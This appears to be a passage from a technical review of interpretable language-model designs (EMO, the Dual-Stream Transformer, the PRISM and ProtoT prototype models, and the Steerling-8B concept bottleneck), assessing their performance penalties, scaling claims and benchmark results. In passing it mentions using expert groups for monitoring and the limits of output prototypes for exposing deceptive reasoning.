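EMO's experts specialize much more clearly than those in an ordinary mixture of experts. Its groups of tokens correspond to topics such as health and US politics, and tokens from one document mostly fall into the same group. When EMO kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, it scored about 1 point lower on that subject, and when it kept an eighth, it scored about 3 points lower. The ordinary mixture scored about 10 points lower with a quarter of its experts and 15 points lower with an eighth.

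Developers might not have to train such a model from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min also applied the document pools to an ordinary mixture-of-experts model for only the last 50 billion tokens of training. With all its experts, this model scored 42.3% on MMLU, close to EMO's 42.8%, but with 16 experts per layer it scored 35.4%, compared with EMO's 39.9%.

EMO constrains the model much less than Monet or MoE-X, which probably helps explain its good performance. People can see which topic a group of experts serves, but the experts are ordinary MLPs whose computations people still can't read. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest using the groups for monitoring. For example, a developer could look more closely when a model uses its creative-writing experts to answer a math question. They have not tested how well this would catch real problems.

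### Splitting the residual stream

Dividing the MLP into experts leaves the rest of the transformer unchanged. Every layer still reads from and adds to one shared list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, so it is hard to tell which component contributed what. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into two streams that add up to the original. Only attention can write to the "token stream", and only the MLPs can write to the "context stream", but both components can read the sum.

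Their design also limits how attention heads, which work in parallel, exchange information. Dense mixing lets every number in one head affect every number in another, as in an ordinary transformer. Kronecker mixing allows one adjustable weight for each pair of heads, so people can read the connections from a small table. Independent mixing allows no exchange. The MLPs can be divided in the same way.

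| Attention | MLP | Loss | Increase in nats | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 0.20 | 22% |

Kerce and Fox recommend Kronecker mixing, which they report raises the loss by 2.5%, compared with about 8% for full independence. The corresponding percentage increases in perplexity are larger. If the reducible loss were 1.5 nats, closing the two gaps would take about 1.3 and 2.3 times the compute, respectively.

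The baseline in this table seems to have the split stream already. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. If the two increases in loss are additive, the recommended model has a loss about 0.15 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's and a perplexity about 16% higher. This is only a rough estimate, because the experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths.

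The constrained models also had fewer parameters than the dense one because Kerce and Fox kept the width fixed, and this may explain part of the loss gap. For a 512 × 512 matrix with eight heads, dense mixing needs 262,144 weights, independent mixing 32,768 and Kronecker mixing 64. A fully independent layer therefore has less than a third of the weights of a dense one. A comparison at equal compute could use a wider constrained model and might find a smaller gap.

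Some evidence suggests that the constraint makes heads more specialized. With independent attention, the best head at matching pronouns to what they refer to was right 48.3% of the time, while heads in the dense model were typically right 25–30% of the time. A test that sharpened attention after training is less convincing, because the models' tolerance of it didn't depend on the constraint. When Kerce and Fox made each position draw almost entirely on one earlier token, loss rose by 20% in the dense model, 16% under Kronecker mixing and 27% under independent mixing. They took this tolerance as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms.

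All of these results come from models with about 29 million parameters, trained on grade-school teaching materials. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that such regular text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn, and that the performance loss may be larger in billion-parameter models trained on more varied data.

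## Prototype language models from small tests to 1.6 billion parameters

ProtoPNet classified birds by comparing parts of each photograph with stored examples, called prototypes. Two later designs use prototypes in language models, where the answer can be any token in the vocabulary. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, which keeps an ordinary transformer and adds prototypes only at its output. Its largest version has 1.6 billion parameters. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoT, which replaces the attention step in every layer with prototypes. The largest ProtoT models have about 50 million parameters, estimated from their width and depth.

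Three of PRISM's four authors list Guide Labs as an affiliation. The company sells interpretable models such as Steerling-8B, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models perform as well as standard ones.

### How PRISM splits up a prediction

After its last layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for the current position, called the final hidden state, z. Multiplying z by an output matrix, W, gives the raw scores, or logits, that go into softmax. PRISM adds a bank of prototypes, each a list as long as z, and describes z as a mixture of the ones most similar to it:

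```
a_i = max(0, cos(z, p_i))   for the k most similar prototypes, 0 for the rest
z_hat = sum of a_i * p_i
r = z - z_hat
logits = W*z = W*r + sum of a_i * (W*p_i)
```

Here p_i is a prototype, a_i is its activation, and cos is the cosine of the angle between z and p_i. The mixture z_hat is the part of the hidden state that the prototypes account for, and r is the residual. The 1.6-billion-parameter model that Ley and colleagues analyze in most detail has 16,384 prototypes and uses at most 32 for each token.

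Since W*p_i is a fixed list of scores, a prototype always favors the same tokens, and only the strength of its contribution changes. This also saves memory, because a direct copy of ProtoPNet would need a weight for every pair of prototype and token. With a vocabulary of 50,259, that would be about 820 million weights, compared with 26 million for PRISM's prototypes.

The last line of the formula is exact because PRISM adds the residual back, so its logits are the same as those an ordinary output layer would compute from z. The prototypes therefore can't rule out any prediction. If PRISM performs worse than a dense model, the cause must be its training, which has to make z easy to describe with prototypes as well as useful for predicting text.

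### Keeping the prototypes close to real text

PRISM's training penalizes the squared length of the residual, so that the prototypes explain as much of z as possible. It also adds two clustering losses. One pulls each prototype toward the most similar hidden state in the current batch, and the other pulls each hidden state toward its most similar prototype.

PRISM's clustering losses keep its prototypes close to hidden states that real text produces, so a person can look up the training passages nearest to a prototype and see what it represents. Without these losses, PRISM would learn a dictionary like a sparse autoencoder's, whose entries need not resemble any such hidden state. ProtoPNet went further by replacing each prototype with a patch from a training image. Ley and colleagues left out that step because a hidden state represents many possible next tokens, while the training text shows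 only the one that followed.

They tested the effect on models with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Standard clustering raised the loss by 0.008 nats, while the typical similarity between a prototype and its nearest real hidden state rose from 0.18 to 0.99. For a sentence about a birthday cake, the prototype with the largest contribution favored "tiger" and "gorilla" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it. Quadrupling the pull of the prototypes toward the text brought the total increase in loss to 0.030 nats.

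In one story, a boy learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", and the model has to supply the next word. Sixteen prototypes were active. One that represented common phrases mostly supported "bit". Another, for practical actions, supported "help", "work" and "fix". A third supported "love", "care" and "effort", and the training passages nearest to it were about love, effort and creativity. This breakdown shows which prototypes made "help" likely and which training passages they resemble, but it doesn't show why those prototypes were active, because an ordinary transformer computed z.

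The residual also matters more than its size suggests. In the standard story model, removing the prototypes' contribution raised the loss by 8.1 nats, so the model's predictions relied mostly on them. But removing the residual still raised the loss by 0.64 nats, increasing perplexity by about 89%. Removing the residual raised the loss by 0.95 nats when only eight prototypes could be active and by 0.20 when 64 could. A shorter list of prototypes is easier to read but leaves more of the prediction unexplained. For the larger models, Ley and colleagues report a small reconstruction error, but not how much the loss rises without the residual.

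Adding prototypes to a finished dense model left the loss about the same, but the prototypes supplied only 60–72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in a PRISM model trained from scratch. The added prototypes were also much less similar to real hidden states than those trained from scratch. A developer who wanted PRISM's full benefits would therefore have to include prototypes from the start of training.

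### From 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM and dense GPT-style models at four sizes on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. At the largest size, they repeated the comparison on text from Nemotron-CC, another web collection, with code and scientific data added. Each pair used the same transformer, optimizer and training schedule. The last column gives average accuracy on seven question-answering tests.

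| Text | Parameters | Perplexity, dense / PRISM | Gap in nats | Accuracy, dense / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 124 million | 21.45 / 23.56 | 0.09 | 44.23% / 42.91% |
| FineWeb | 350 million | 17.83 / 20.22 | 0.13 | 46.20% / 44.88% |
| FineWeb | 760 million | 16.18 / 18.38 | 0.13 | 47.35% / 45.22% |
| FineWeb | 1.6 billion | 15.24 / 15.96 | 0.05 | 48.89% / 48.95% |
| Nemotron | 1.6 billion | 15.50 / 17.90 | 0.14 | 49.67% / 47.32% |

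The fourth row is the best evidence for parity. At 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb, the two models had nearly identical average accuracy, although PRISM's perplexity was about 5% worse.

The gap appears to close with size in the FineWeb rows, but the largest model also had different settings. The three smaller PRISM models had 8,192 prototypes, of which up to 256 could be active. The largest, which Ley and colleagues call a "later stronger run", had twice as many prototypes, at most 32 active, and clustering losses at half their previous weight. The story models suggest that weaker clustering lowers the loss, though by less than the improvement here. The comparison includes no smaller model with the new settings, so the effects of size and settings can't be separated.

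The gap grew from 0.09 to 0.13 nats across the three models with the same settings, and the 760-million-parameter PRISM had a higher perplexity than a dense model less than half its size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, PRISM's deficit rose from 0.9 points to 2.3 and then 3.5. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. All the models also trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest saw about 80 tokens per parameter and the largest only six. Still, these runs don't support the idea that scale alone removes the penalty.

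The average accuracies are also noisy. PRISM's 2.1-point deficit at 760 million parameters came largely from one test of yes-or-no questions, on which it scored nine points lower. On the same test, the Nemotron version's score fluctuated by several points during training.

Ley and colleagues report that PRISM beats its dense baselines or stays within 2.5 points of them. That margin is wide for these tests, since making the dense model 13 times larger, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, raised its average on FineWeb by only 4.7 points.

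Ley and Adebayo (2025) used a different margin in *PRISM*, the announcement on Guide Labs' website, reporting that the models stayed within 5% of unconstrained ones on validation loss and benchmarks. At a loss of 2.8 nats, a 5% increase is 0.14 nats, which raises perplexity by about 15%.

### How much extra training closes the gap

On Nemotron, PRISM needed five times as much training text as the dense model to reach a similar average accuracy. It scored 49.75% after 50 billion tokens, while the dense model scored 49.67% after 10 billion. A dense model trained on 50 billion tokens would presumably have improved too, but there is none to compare.

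Perplexity gives a steadier estimate of the extra training PRISM needs. By interpolation, PRISM matched the dense model's perplexity on Nemotron after about 43 billion tokens, or 4.3 times the compute. On FineWeb, it needed roughly 1.5 times the compute, although its second 10 billion tokens repeated the first. Both estimates are for a fixed model size. With the best split of compute between model size and data, the multipliers would probably be lower, at about 2.5 on Nemotron and 1.4 on FineWeb if the dense model's reducible loss is 1 nat.

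The penalty at the next size up is hard to forecast because the FineWeb result suggests a small one and the Nemotron result suggests a large one. Ley and colleagues don't explain why the gaps differ so much.

The prototypes add few parameters and slow training only slightly. A bank of 16,384 prototypes adds 10% to the parameters of the smallest model and 1.7% to those of the largest, because its size grows only with the transformer's width. The largest PRISM trained at 97% of the dense model's speed. The parameter overhead falls this steeply only if larger models need no more prototypes than smaller ones, which may not be true. But even if they needed several times as many, the extra parameters would matter much less than the extra training that PRISM needed on Nemotron.

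### Tracing and suppressing behavior

Ley and colleagues designed PRISM mainly for training data attribution, which estimates which training examples influenced an output. Standard methods must use all of a model's parameters, while PRISM needs to store only the few prototypes that each training token activated and some summary statistics. In a test on the 124-million-parameter story model, this made attribution 470 times faster than a leading method. The fast version kept about 80% of the training sequences that PRISM's own slower calculation ranked in the top 5%. This benefit could justify some loss of performance, because attribution in a dense model can't be done with so little computation.

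People can also reduce a prototype's influence while the model generates text. To reduce sexual content, Ley and colleagues picked 86 prototypes whose favored tokens matched keywords, then subtracted those prototypes' contributions from the logits. Another language model scored 50,000 pairs of outputs, one with the change and one without. The average score for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and the score for writing quality did not change noticeably.

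The intervention was less precise than these averages suggest. Of the outputs that originally had no sexual content, 12% scored higher afterwards. Some of the 86 prototypes represented general language about gender rather than sexual content. But the test shows that the prototypes affect what the model writes, which may not be true of a description added after training.

### ProtoT's channels

Ordinary attention lets each position take information directly from any earlier one. ProtoT sends that information through 32 shared channels in each layer, each with its own prototype:

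1. The write gate compares every earlier token with the 32 prototypes. Softmax turns the similarities into shares, which set how much the token contributes to each channel.
2. Each channel keeps a weighted average of what earlier tokens have written to it. Older contributions fade, at a rate that the model learns separately for each channel.
3. The read gate compares the current token with the same prototypes and mixes the channels according to the resulting shares.

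For the token at position i, the calculation is

```
m_k = sum over j<i of b_k^(i-j) * w_jk * V*x_j
      divided by sum over j<i of b_k^(i-j) * w_jk
output = U * (sum over k of s_k * m_k)
```

Here x_j is the list of numbers for an earlier token, w_jk is the share it writes to channel k, and m_k is the channel's content. b_k is the fading rate, between 0 and 1, s_k is the share that the current token reads from the channel, and V and U are learned matrices. V halves the length of each token's list to save compute. The rest of the network, including the MLPs, follows LLaMA-3, an ordinary transformer.

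A channel that received unrelated kinds of token would blend them into a meaningless average, so training should favor giving each channel a consistent subject. Yordanov and colleagues found prototypes for negative contractions such as "don't" and "isn't", for dates, and for words about women. The channels that faded fastest tended to carry repetitive material such as "in the" and "of the". When a language model rated the sentences that most strongly activated each prototype, the themes in ProtoT were rated clearer and less mixed than those in the attention heads of a LLaMA-style model.

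Evidence that the channels control particular predictions is weaker. In the sentence that most strongly activated the prototype for women, blocking its write gate lowered the probability of the word "women" by 16.6% of its original value. In the four other sentences where "women" was a plausible next word, the effect ranged from a 2.3% fall to a 3.5% rise. Blocking a prototype for New Zealand was more convincing, lowering the probability of "Zealand" by up to 21.5%, but in one sentence the fall was only 2.3%. Perplexity changed little in most of these tests, so the edits generally did little damage.

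### A gap that widens with context length

Yordanov and colleagues compared ProtoT with a LLaMA-style transformer of the same width and number of layers. With about 12 million parameters and a context (the amount of text a model can use at once) of 256 tokens, ProtoT's perplexity was 15.0% worse. When they doubled the width, number of layers and context and used about 19 times as much training data, it was 14.3% worse.

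They take this as evidence that ProtoT keeps up with LLaMA as both grow, or even gains on it slightly. The gap went from about 0.140 to 0.134 nats, which is almost no change. Even if the gap stays constant as the models grow, ProtoT would need a growing multiple of LLaMA's compute to match its loss.

Lengthening the context while keeping the small models' size fixed gave a very different result.

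| Context in tokens | LLaMA-style | ProtoT | ProtoT's excess perplexity | ProtoT at twice the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 78.7 | about 90.5 | 15% | 91.6 |
| 1,024 | 62.7 | 80.7 | 29% | 70.3 |
| 2,048 | 61.9 | 83.0 | 34% | 70.2 |

The gap roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.29 nats. ProtoT did slightly worse with 2,048 tokens than with 1,024, despite the additional context.

The likely cause is the limited capacity of the channels. In the small model, each layer has 32 channels of 128 numbers, or 4,096 numbers in total. These have to summarize all the earlier text, whether it is 256 tokens long or 2,048. Attention keeps a separate record of each token, so it can retrieve one name from the beginning of a long passage, whereas ProtoT would already have averaged that name with other tokens.

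To find out which part of the design was most restrictive, Yordanov and colleagues doubled the number of channels, the number of layers and the width, one at a time. At 2,048 tokens, doubling the channels lowered the perplexity from 83.0 to 76.1, doubling the layers lowered it to 71.8, and doubling the width lowered it to 70.2. Width helped most, probably because it lets every channel hold more information. But even the double-width ProtoT was 13% worse than a LLaMA-style model of the original width.

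Fading may add to the problem, because in three quarters of the larger model's channels, a token's contribution halved at least once every 13.4 tokens. Information can travel further by passing through several layers, but each layer blends it with other information again.

Mamba and DeltaNet, two designs without interpretability constraints, also compress earlier text into a fixed amount of space but perform better. Mamba's perplexity was about 9% worse than the LLaMA-style model's at both 256 and 2,048 tokens, and DeltaNet's deficit shrank from 15% to 9%. ProtoT's widening gap therefore seems to come from its particular channels, which also make it interpretable.

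Yordanov and colleagues expect the bottleneck to matter less in practice, because larger models have wider channels. Their larger model partly supports this, since its gap stayed near 14% at 512 tokens. They did not test it on longer contexts, where the same problem would recur even in a wider model.

ProtoT's main practical advantage is that its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. In a speed test, ProtoT was less than half as fast as the LLaMA-style model at 2,048 tokens, overtook it at 32,768, and was about three times as fast at 131,072. However, the perplexity results stop at 2,048 tokens, one-sixteenth of the length at which ProtoT overtook the other model, and the comparisons so far suggest that its predictions get relatively worse as texts get longer.

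### Text generation and language understanding

ProtoT did better when another language model, Gemma-3-4B, judged pairs of continuations written by the larger models. The scores used the Elo system from chess, in which a higher rating means more wins.

| Model | Perplexity | Elo rating for generated text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 25.8 | 975 | 71.6 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 1,042 | 68.6 |
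| ProtoT | 29.5 | 1,021 | 67.6 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 962 | 64.5 |

ProtoT's lead of 46 Elo points over the LLaMA-style model means that it would win about 57% of their comparisons. With 100 prompts, that could easily be due to chance. The published samples are also poor, and most of the models soon start repeating themselves. For a prompt about prostate cancer, ProtoT wrote three times that the risk is higher in men than in women. A judge comparing such texts may just be choosing the one with the less annoying repetition, so the result is weak evidence that ProtoT writes better.

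GLUE is a set of nine tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. After further training on each test, ProtoT scored four points below the LLaMA-style model and one point below Mamba, and beat only DeltaNet. Yordanov and colleagues call this competitive with the other designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length, which is fair, but ProtoT did not match the ordinary transformer. It came close to the LLaMA-style model on judging whether a film review was positive (90.0% against 90.8%) and was furthest behind on rating how similar two sentences are in meaning (66.2 against 78.3).

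### Constraining the output or the computation

PRISM's performance depends largely on how its designers weight the extra losses. If they set all the weights to zero, PRISM would train exactly like a dense model, and the residual would carry whatever the prototypes missed. The designers can therefore bring its performance as close to a dense model's as they like by accepting a less complete explanation. This makes PRISM easier to scale safely than ProtoT, but a loss that matches a dense model's is uninformative without a measure of how much the prototypes explain.

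In ProtoT, a token's own information can skip the prototype step, but information from earlier tokens has to pass through the channels. This constraint reduces performance more when a task requires more information from earlier text, so a test on short passages can miss most of the loss.

In return, ProtoT shows, in every layer, which channels carried information forward and which earlier tokens contributed to them. PRISM doesn't show this. Its 1.6-billion-parameter model uses prototypes only after 48 layers of ordinary attention and MLPs. If that model reached a conclusion by deceptive or faulty reasoning, the prototypes could show which kinds of training text its next word resembled, but probably not the reasoning.

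Ley and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose adding prototypes inside the transformer's layers, so people could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones. Each layer could keep a residual to protect performance. But each residual would feed into the next layer, so small unexplained parts could add up and leave much of the final prediction unexplained. Even with a single prototype layer, removing the residual hurt performance on children's stories. PRISM's near-parity with prototypes only at the output is therefore weak evidence of how much performance a version with prototypes throughout would lose.

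## A concept bottleneck in an eight-billion-parameter language model

PRISM's prototypes have no names, so people must infer what each one represents from the tokens it favors and the training text near it. Steerling-8B, also from Guide Labs, starts from a library of about 33,000 concepts that had names and descriptions before training began. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest concept-based model available.

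Guide Labs released the model's weights with *Steerling-8B* (2026). A longer paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), reports the scaling experiments and concludes that interpretability constraints bring "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". If that is right, it is the most important result so far for anyone hoping to build an interpretable frontier model.

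Earlier concept-bottleneck language models were much narrower than Steerling and used far fewer named concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025) defined separate concepts for each dataset, such as sport and business for news articles. Backpack language models gave each token several "sense" vectors instead of named concepts.

### From hidden state to concepts

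Steerling is a diffusion language model, trained to predict the original tokens after a random share of them has been replaced with a mask marker. To generate text, it fills in a block of 64 masks one at a time, starting with the position where it is most confident. Each token can draw on its own block and all earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model learns to treat a mask as missing information, so people can estimate an input token's influence by comparing it with a mask.

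The concept module comes after the last transformer layer. It splits the final hidden state, h, into three parts:

```
k_hat = sum of k_i * K_i     (33,732 named concepts)
u_hat = sum of u_j * U_j     (101,196 learned concepts)
e     = h - k_hat - u_hat    (residual)
logits = W*k_hat + W*u_hat + W*e
```

Here two small networks compute the activations k_i and u_j, each between 0 and 1, from h. K_i and U_j are the concepts' directions, each a list of numbers as long as h, and W is the output matrix. Like a PRISM prototype, a concept always favors the same tokens. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 learned concepts contribute to any one token, so a person can list everything that contributed to its score.

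As in PRISM, the residual makes the breakdown exact, and any loss of performance must come from training. The three parts would add up just as exactly if the concepts were meaningless, so the module is only loosely a bottleneck.

Guide Labs built the library with a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, which gave about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and a smaller model labeled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

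In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw words typical of each concept and rated how well different names fitted. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on individual passages are less reliable. Another language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

### The training losses

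Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

- The language-modeling loss penalizes wrong predictions of the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss penalizes named concepts that don't match the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the concept only has to appear somewhere in it. If the model gives a concept a 10% probability at each of five hidden tokens, its combined probability is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, and the loss compares that figure with the label.
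- The reconstruction loss trains the learned concepts to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the correct named concepts, which keeps the residual small.
- The independence loss penalizes correlation between the named and learned parts, so that the learned concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

During pretraining, the last two losses adjust only the network that computes the learned concepts, so they don't directly affect the transformer. This may help explain why the module does limited damage to performance.

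Two other measures push the model to use its concepts properly. Early in training, the software usually feeds the output layer the correct named concepts instead of the predicted ones. This technique, called teacher forcing, discourages concept leakage. The software also drops the residual at random so the model can't rely on it completely.

### Why Guide Labs kept the residual

The first published version of the module had a stricter design with no residual, so the output layer received only the sum of the named and learned concepts (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*).

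Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag leveled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual. Guessing among the test's four choices gives 25%, so the model without the residual lost almost half of its advantage over chance. They kept the residual because they didn't know how this penalty would grow at larger scale.

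The scaling results therefore apply to the looser design. A model that had to express everything through its concepts would probably perform noticeably worse, even with 100,000 learned concepts to cover what the named ones miss.

### Testing the "small, fixed offset"

Ismail and colleagues had already called interpretability a "fixed tax". They trained next-token and diffusion language models at three sizes, with and without the concept bottleneck. On a log-log plot of loss against compute, each family's lines with and without the bottleneck were nearly parallel.

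Madsen and colleagues then ran an IsoFLOP sweep of next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They trained each of these four families at four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes per budget. The transformers had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters. They describe the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 FLOPs, a factor of about 50.

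They fitted the results with a simple power law that has no irreducible loss, and its exponent shows how quickly loss falls with compute. They also fitted the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, which includes an irreducible loss.

| Family | Loss exponent | Drop in loss per tenfold compute | Fitted irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.857 (1.52 to 1.93) |
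| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.193 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.658 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.942 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The "offset" that Madsen and colleagues call small and fixed is the difference between the exponents, not a fixed gap in loss. If one model's loss falls faster than the other's, the gap between them changes as compute increases. The uncertainty intervals for the exponents don't overlap within either pair, so the lines in this sweep measurably differ in slope.

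The change favors the interpretable models. Taken literally, the fits mean that these models catch up with ordinary models and eventually overtake them, with a much lower irreducible loss. It is hard to believe that the concept labels make text this much more predictable, even though they give the models extra information during training.

Madsen and colleagues offer a better explanation. All the models use the same library, which is far too big for the smallest ones. In the 10-million-parameter model, the module accounts for 89% of the parameters. The small interpretable models therefore do worse than they would with a suitable library, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Ivgi and colleagues found the same kind of error when they used poor settings for small models.

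The module's compute explains part of the handicap. By the formula Madsen and colleagues use, the module takes about two thirds of the arithmetic in the smallest model, 24% at 200 million parameters, 9% at 1.5 billion and 3% in Steerling. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference in slope. When the module's share falls from 24% to 9%, the transformer gets about 20% more compute, which would lower the loss by about 1%, while the next-token exponents imply that the interpretable models gained about 3.5% on the ordinary ones over their range of budgets. The rest may come from small hidden states having to represent so many concepts, or from training settings. Madsen and colleagues used one peak learning rate for every size and family, which could change the slope of any of the curves.

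Madsen and colleagues also don't state how many nats separate the models with and without the module at any budget. They only plot the losses, so readers can't convert the fitted exponents into a compute multiplier. The sweep is good evidence that the penalty did not grow over this range, but it doesn't establish that the penalty is fixed or how large it would be in a frontier model.

### Why the module's share of parameters falls

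The module takes up a smaller share of larger models because it grows more slowly than the rest of the model. Each named concept needs two lists of numbers as long as the hidden state, one to detect the concept and one for its direction. Doubling the transformer's width therefore roughly doubles the number of weights used for named concepts, but it quadruples the number in each transformer layer, and larger models usually have more layers too. The module's share falls from 89% at 10 million parameters to about 4% in Steerling, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to be less than 1% at frontier scale.

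This calculation assumes that the library stays the same size, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model. They would take up a smaller share of the parameters in a frontier model, which is much wider, but the overhead would no longer be negligible.

Parameter overhead is also a poor guide to the drop in performance, as PRISM's need for extra training showed. The drop depends more on how much the extra loss terms interfere with learning to predict text, and the overhead's falling share of parameters is weak evidence about that.

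### The forecast for Steerling

Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast Steerling's loss. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep. The measured loss was 2.72 nats. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, much closer than the simple power law's 2.25.

An error of 0.11 nats is respectable for such a long extrapolation, especially since Steerling's training data and schedule differed from those of the small models. But it amounts to about 12% in perplexity, and is more than five times the 0.02-nat gap that could already matter to a frontier developer. Marin's forecast was much closer over a similarly long extrapolation, and Marin registered it before training, whereas Madsen and colleagues made their fit after the run.

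The forecast also covers only the interpretable model. Measuring the penalty would require the loss of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained with the same data and compute, which Guide Labs does not report. The fitted curves can't replace that comparison. The curve for ordinary diffusion models never falls below 2.658 nats, while the forecast for the interpretable model is 2.61, so if both fits were right, adding the module would improve an 8-billion-parameter model. It is much more likely that at least one fit is inaccurate, and the intervals for the irreducible losses are wide enough to allow for that.

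Comparing Steerling's loss with a next-token model's wouldn't help either. For diffusion models, researchers can only estimate an upper bound on the loss, and the estimate depends on how they choose the masks. Four methods applied to the same diffusion models gave irreducible losses from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

### Benchmarks against other open models

Because the model has no twin, the remaining evidence on its performance is a comparison with other open models of about the same size, which date from 2023 to early 2025. The table gives average scores before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to answer requests.

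| Model | Before tuning (seven tests) | After tuning (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The columns use different sets of tests, so the drop from 51.6 to 33.6 doesn't mean that tuning made Steerling worse. On the four tests in both columns, its scores changed by at most five points. But it did fall further behind its peers. Before tuning, it was about 11% below their average, close to the 10% that Madsen and colleagues report, and after tuning it was 26% below.

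Madsen and colleagues estimate that every peer used 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. This makes Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 more impressive and its deficit against LLaMA3 less damning, but it also means that nobody can tell how much of any deficit comes from the concept module. An ordinary model with Steerling's compute and data might have scored 52 or 58.

LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Before tuning, Steerling almost equaled it on HellaSwag (70.3 against 70.5) and beat it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (52.3 against 45.9). It was far behind on MMLU (46.4 against 65.9) and on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K (44.4 against 70.3). If the module reduced performance in general, the results would probably be more even across benchmarks. Only a little over 100 billion of Steerling's 1.2 trillion pretraining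 tokens were math and code, which probably explains much of the math deficit.

Differences in testing also make the comparison less reliable. Most of the peers' scores come from their developers' own reports. OLMo 2 scored 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, while every other model scored between 46 and 53, which suggests that its developers used an easier format. Steerling's diffusion design could also have helped or hurt its scores, and there is no large next-token version to compare it with.

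The benchmarks show that a model with a concept module can match a useful open model from 2023, which is an achievement but falls well short of showing parity.

### What the small tests missed

Before the full run, Madsen and colleagues tested their main design choices on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Several problems appeared only later.

The masking schedule did the most harm. It raised the average share of hidden tokens from 20% at the start of training to 80% at the end, which made the task gradually harder. In the small tests, this schedule gave a slightly lower loss than masking at a uniformly random rate, and other measures were about the same. In the full run, scores on MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, peaked around the midpoint and then declined. The MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak, to 29.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

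The likely reason is the length of the run. The small tests used about 20 billion tokens, perhaps 10 billion of them with more than half the text hidden. The full run used about 600 billion that way, with little context for the model to learn from. Madsen and colleagues checked this by continuing training from the final checkpoint for 10 billion tokens. MMLU rose to 41.6% with uniform masking and fell to 28.0% with heavy masking. It reached 46.4% after the full second stage of training, which used 150 billion tokens with uniform masking and more math and code.

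The validation loss leveled off while the MMLU score was falling, so anyone who judged the run by loss alone would have missed the decline.

For the first two thirds of pretraining, the named and learned parts stayed nearly independent. Then the independence loss rose sharply, to about 2.7, which means the two parts had begun to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy masking combined with the gradual withdrawal of teacher forcing. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing, without a separate test like the one they ran for MMLU. A revised penalty in the second stage lowered the loss to about 1.5, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.9.

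The model also responded poorly to steering, in which a person adds a concept's direction to the hidden states to make the model write about it. About a third of the concepts tested never activated, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The model's training had not included such changes. Four short rounds of training with steering helped. On scales from 0 to 2, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 at the earlier checkpoint to 1.25 at the later one, and text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier checkpoint for the concept in a prompt had scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality, so steering still produced much worse writing.

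These failures don't prove that interpretable models scale badly. The masking problem, for example, came from the diffusion training, not the concepts. But an interpretable design adds new losses and schedules that researchers have little experience with at large scale, and results from small tests can be misleading for each of them.

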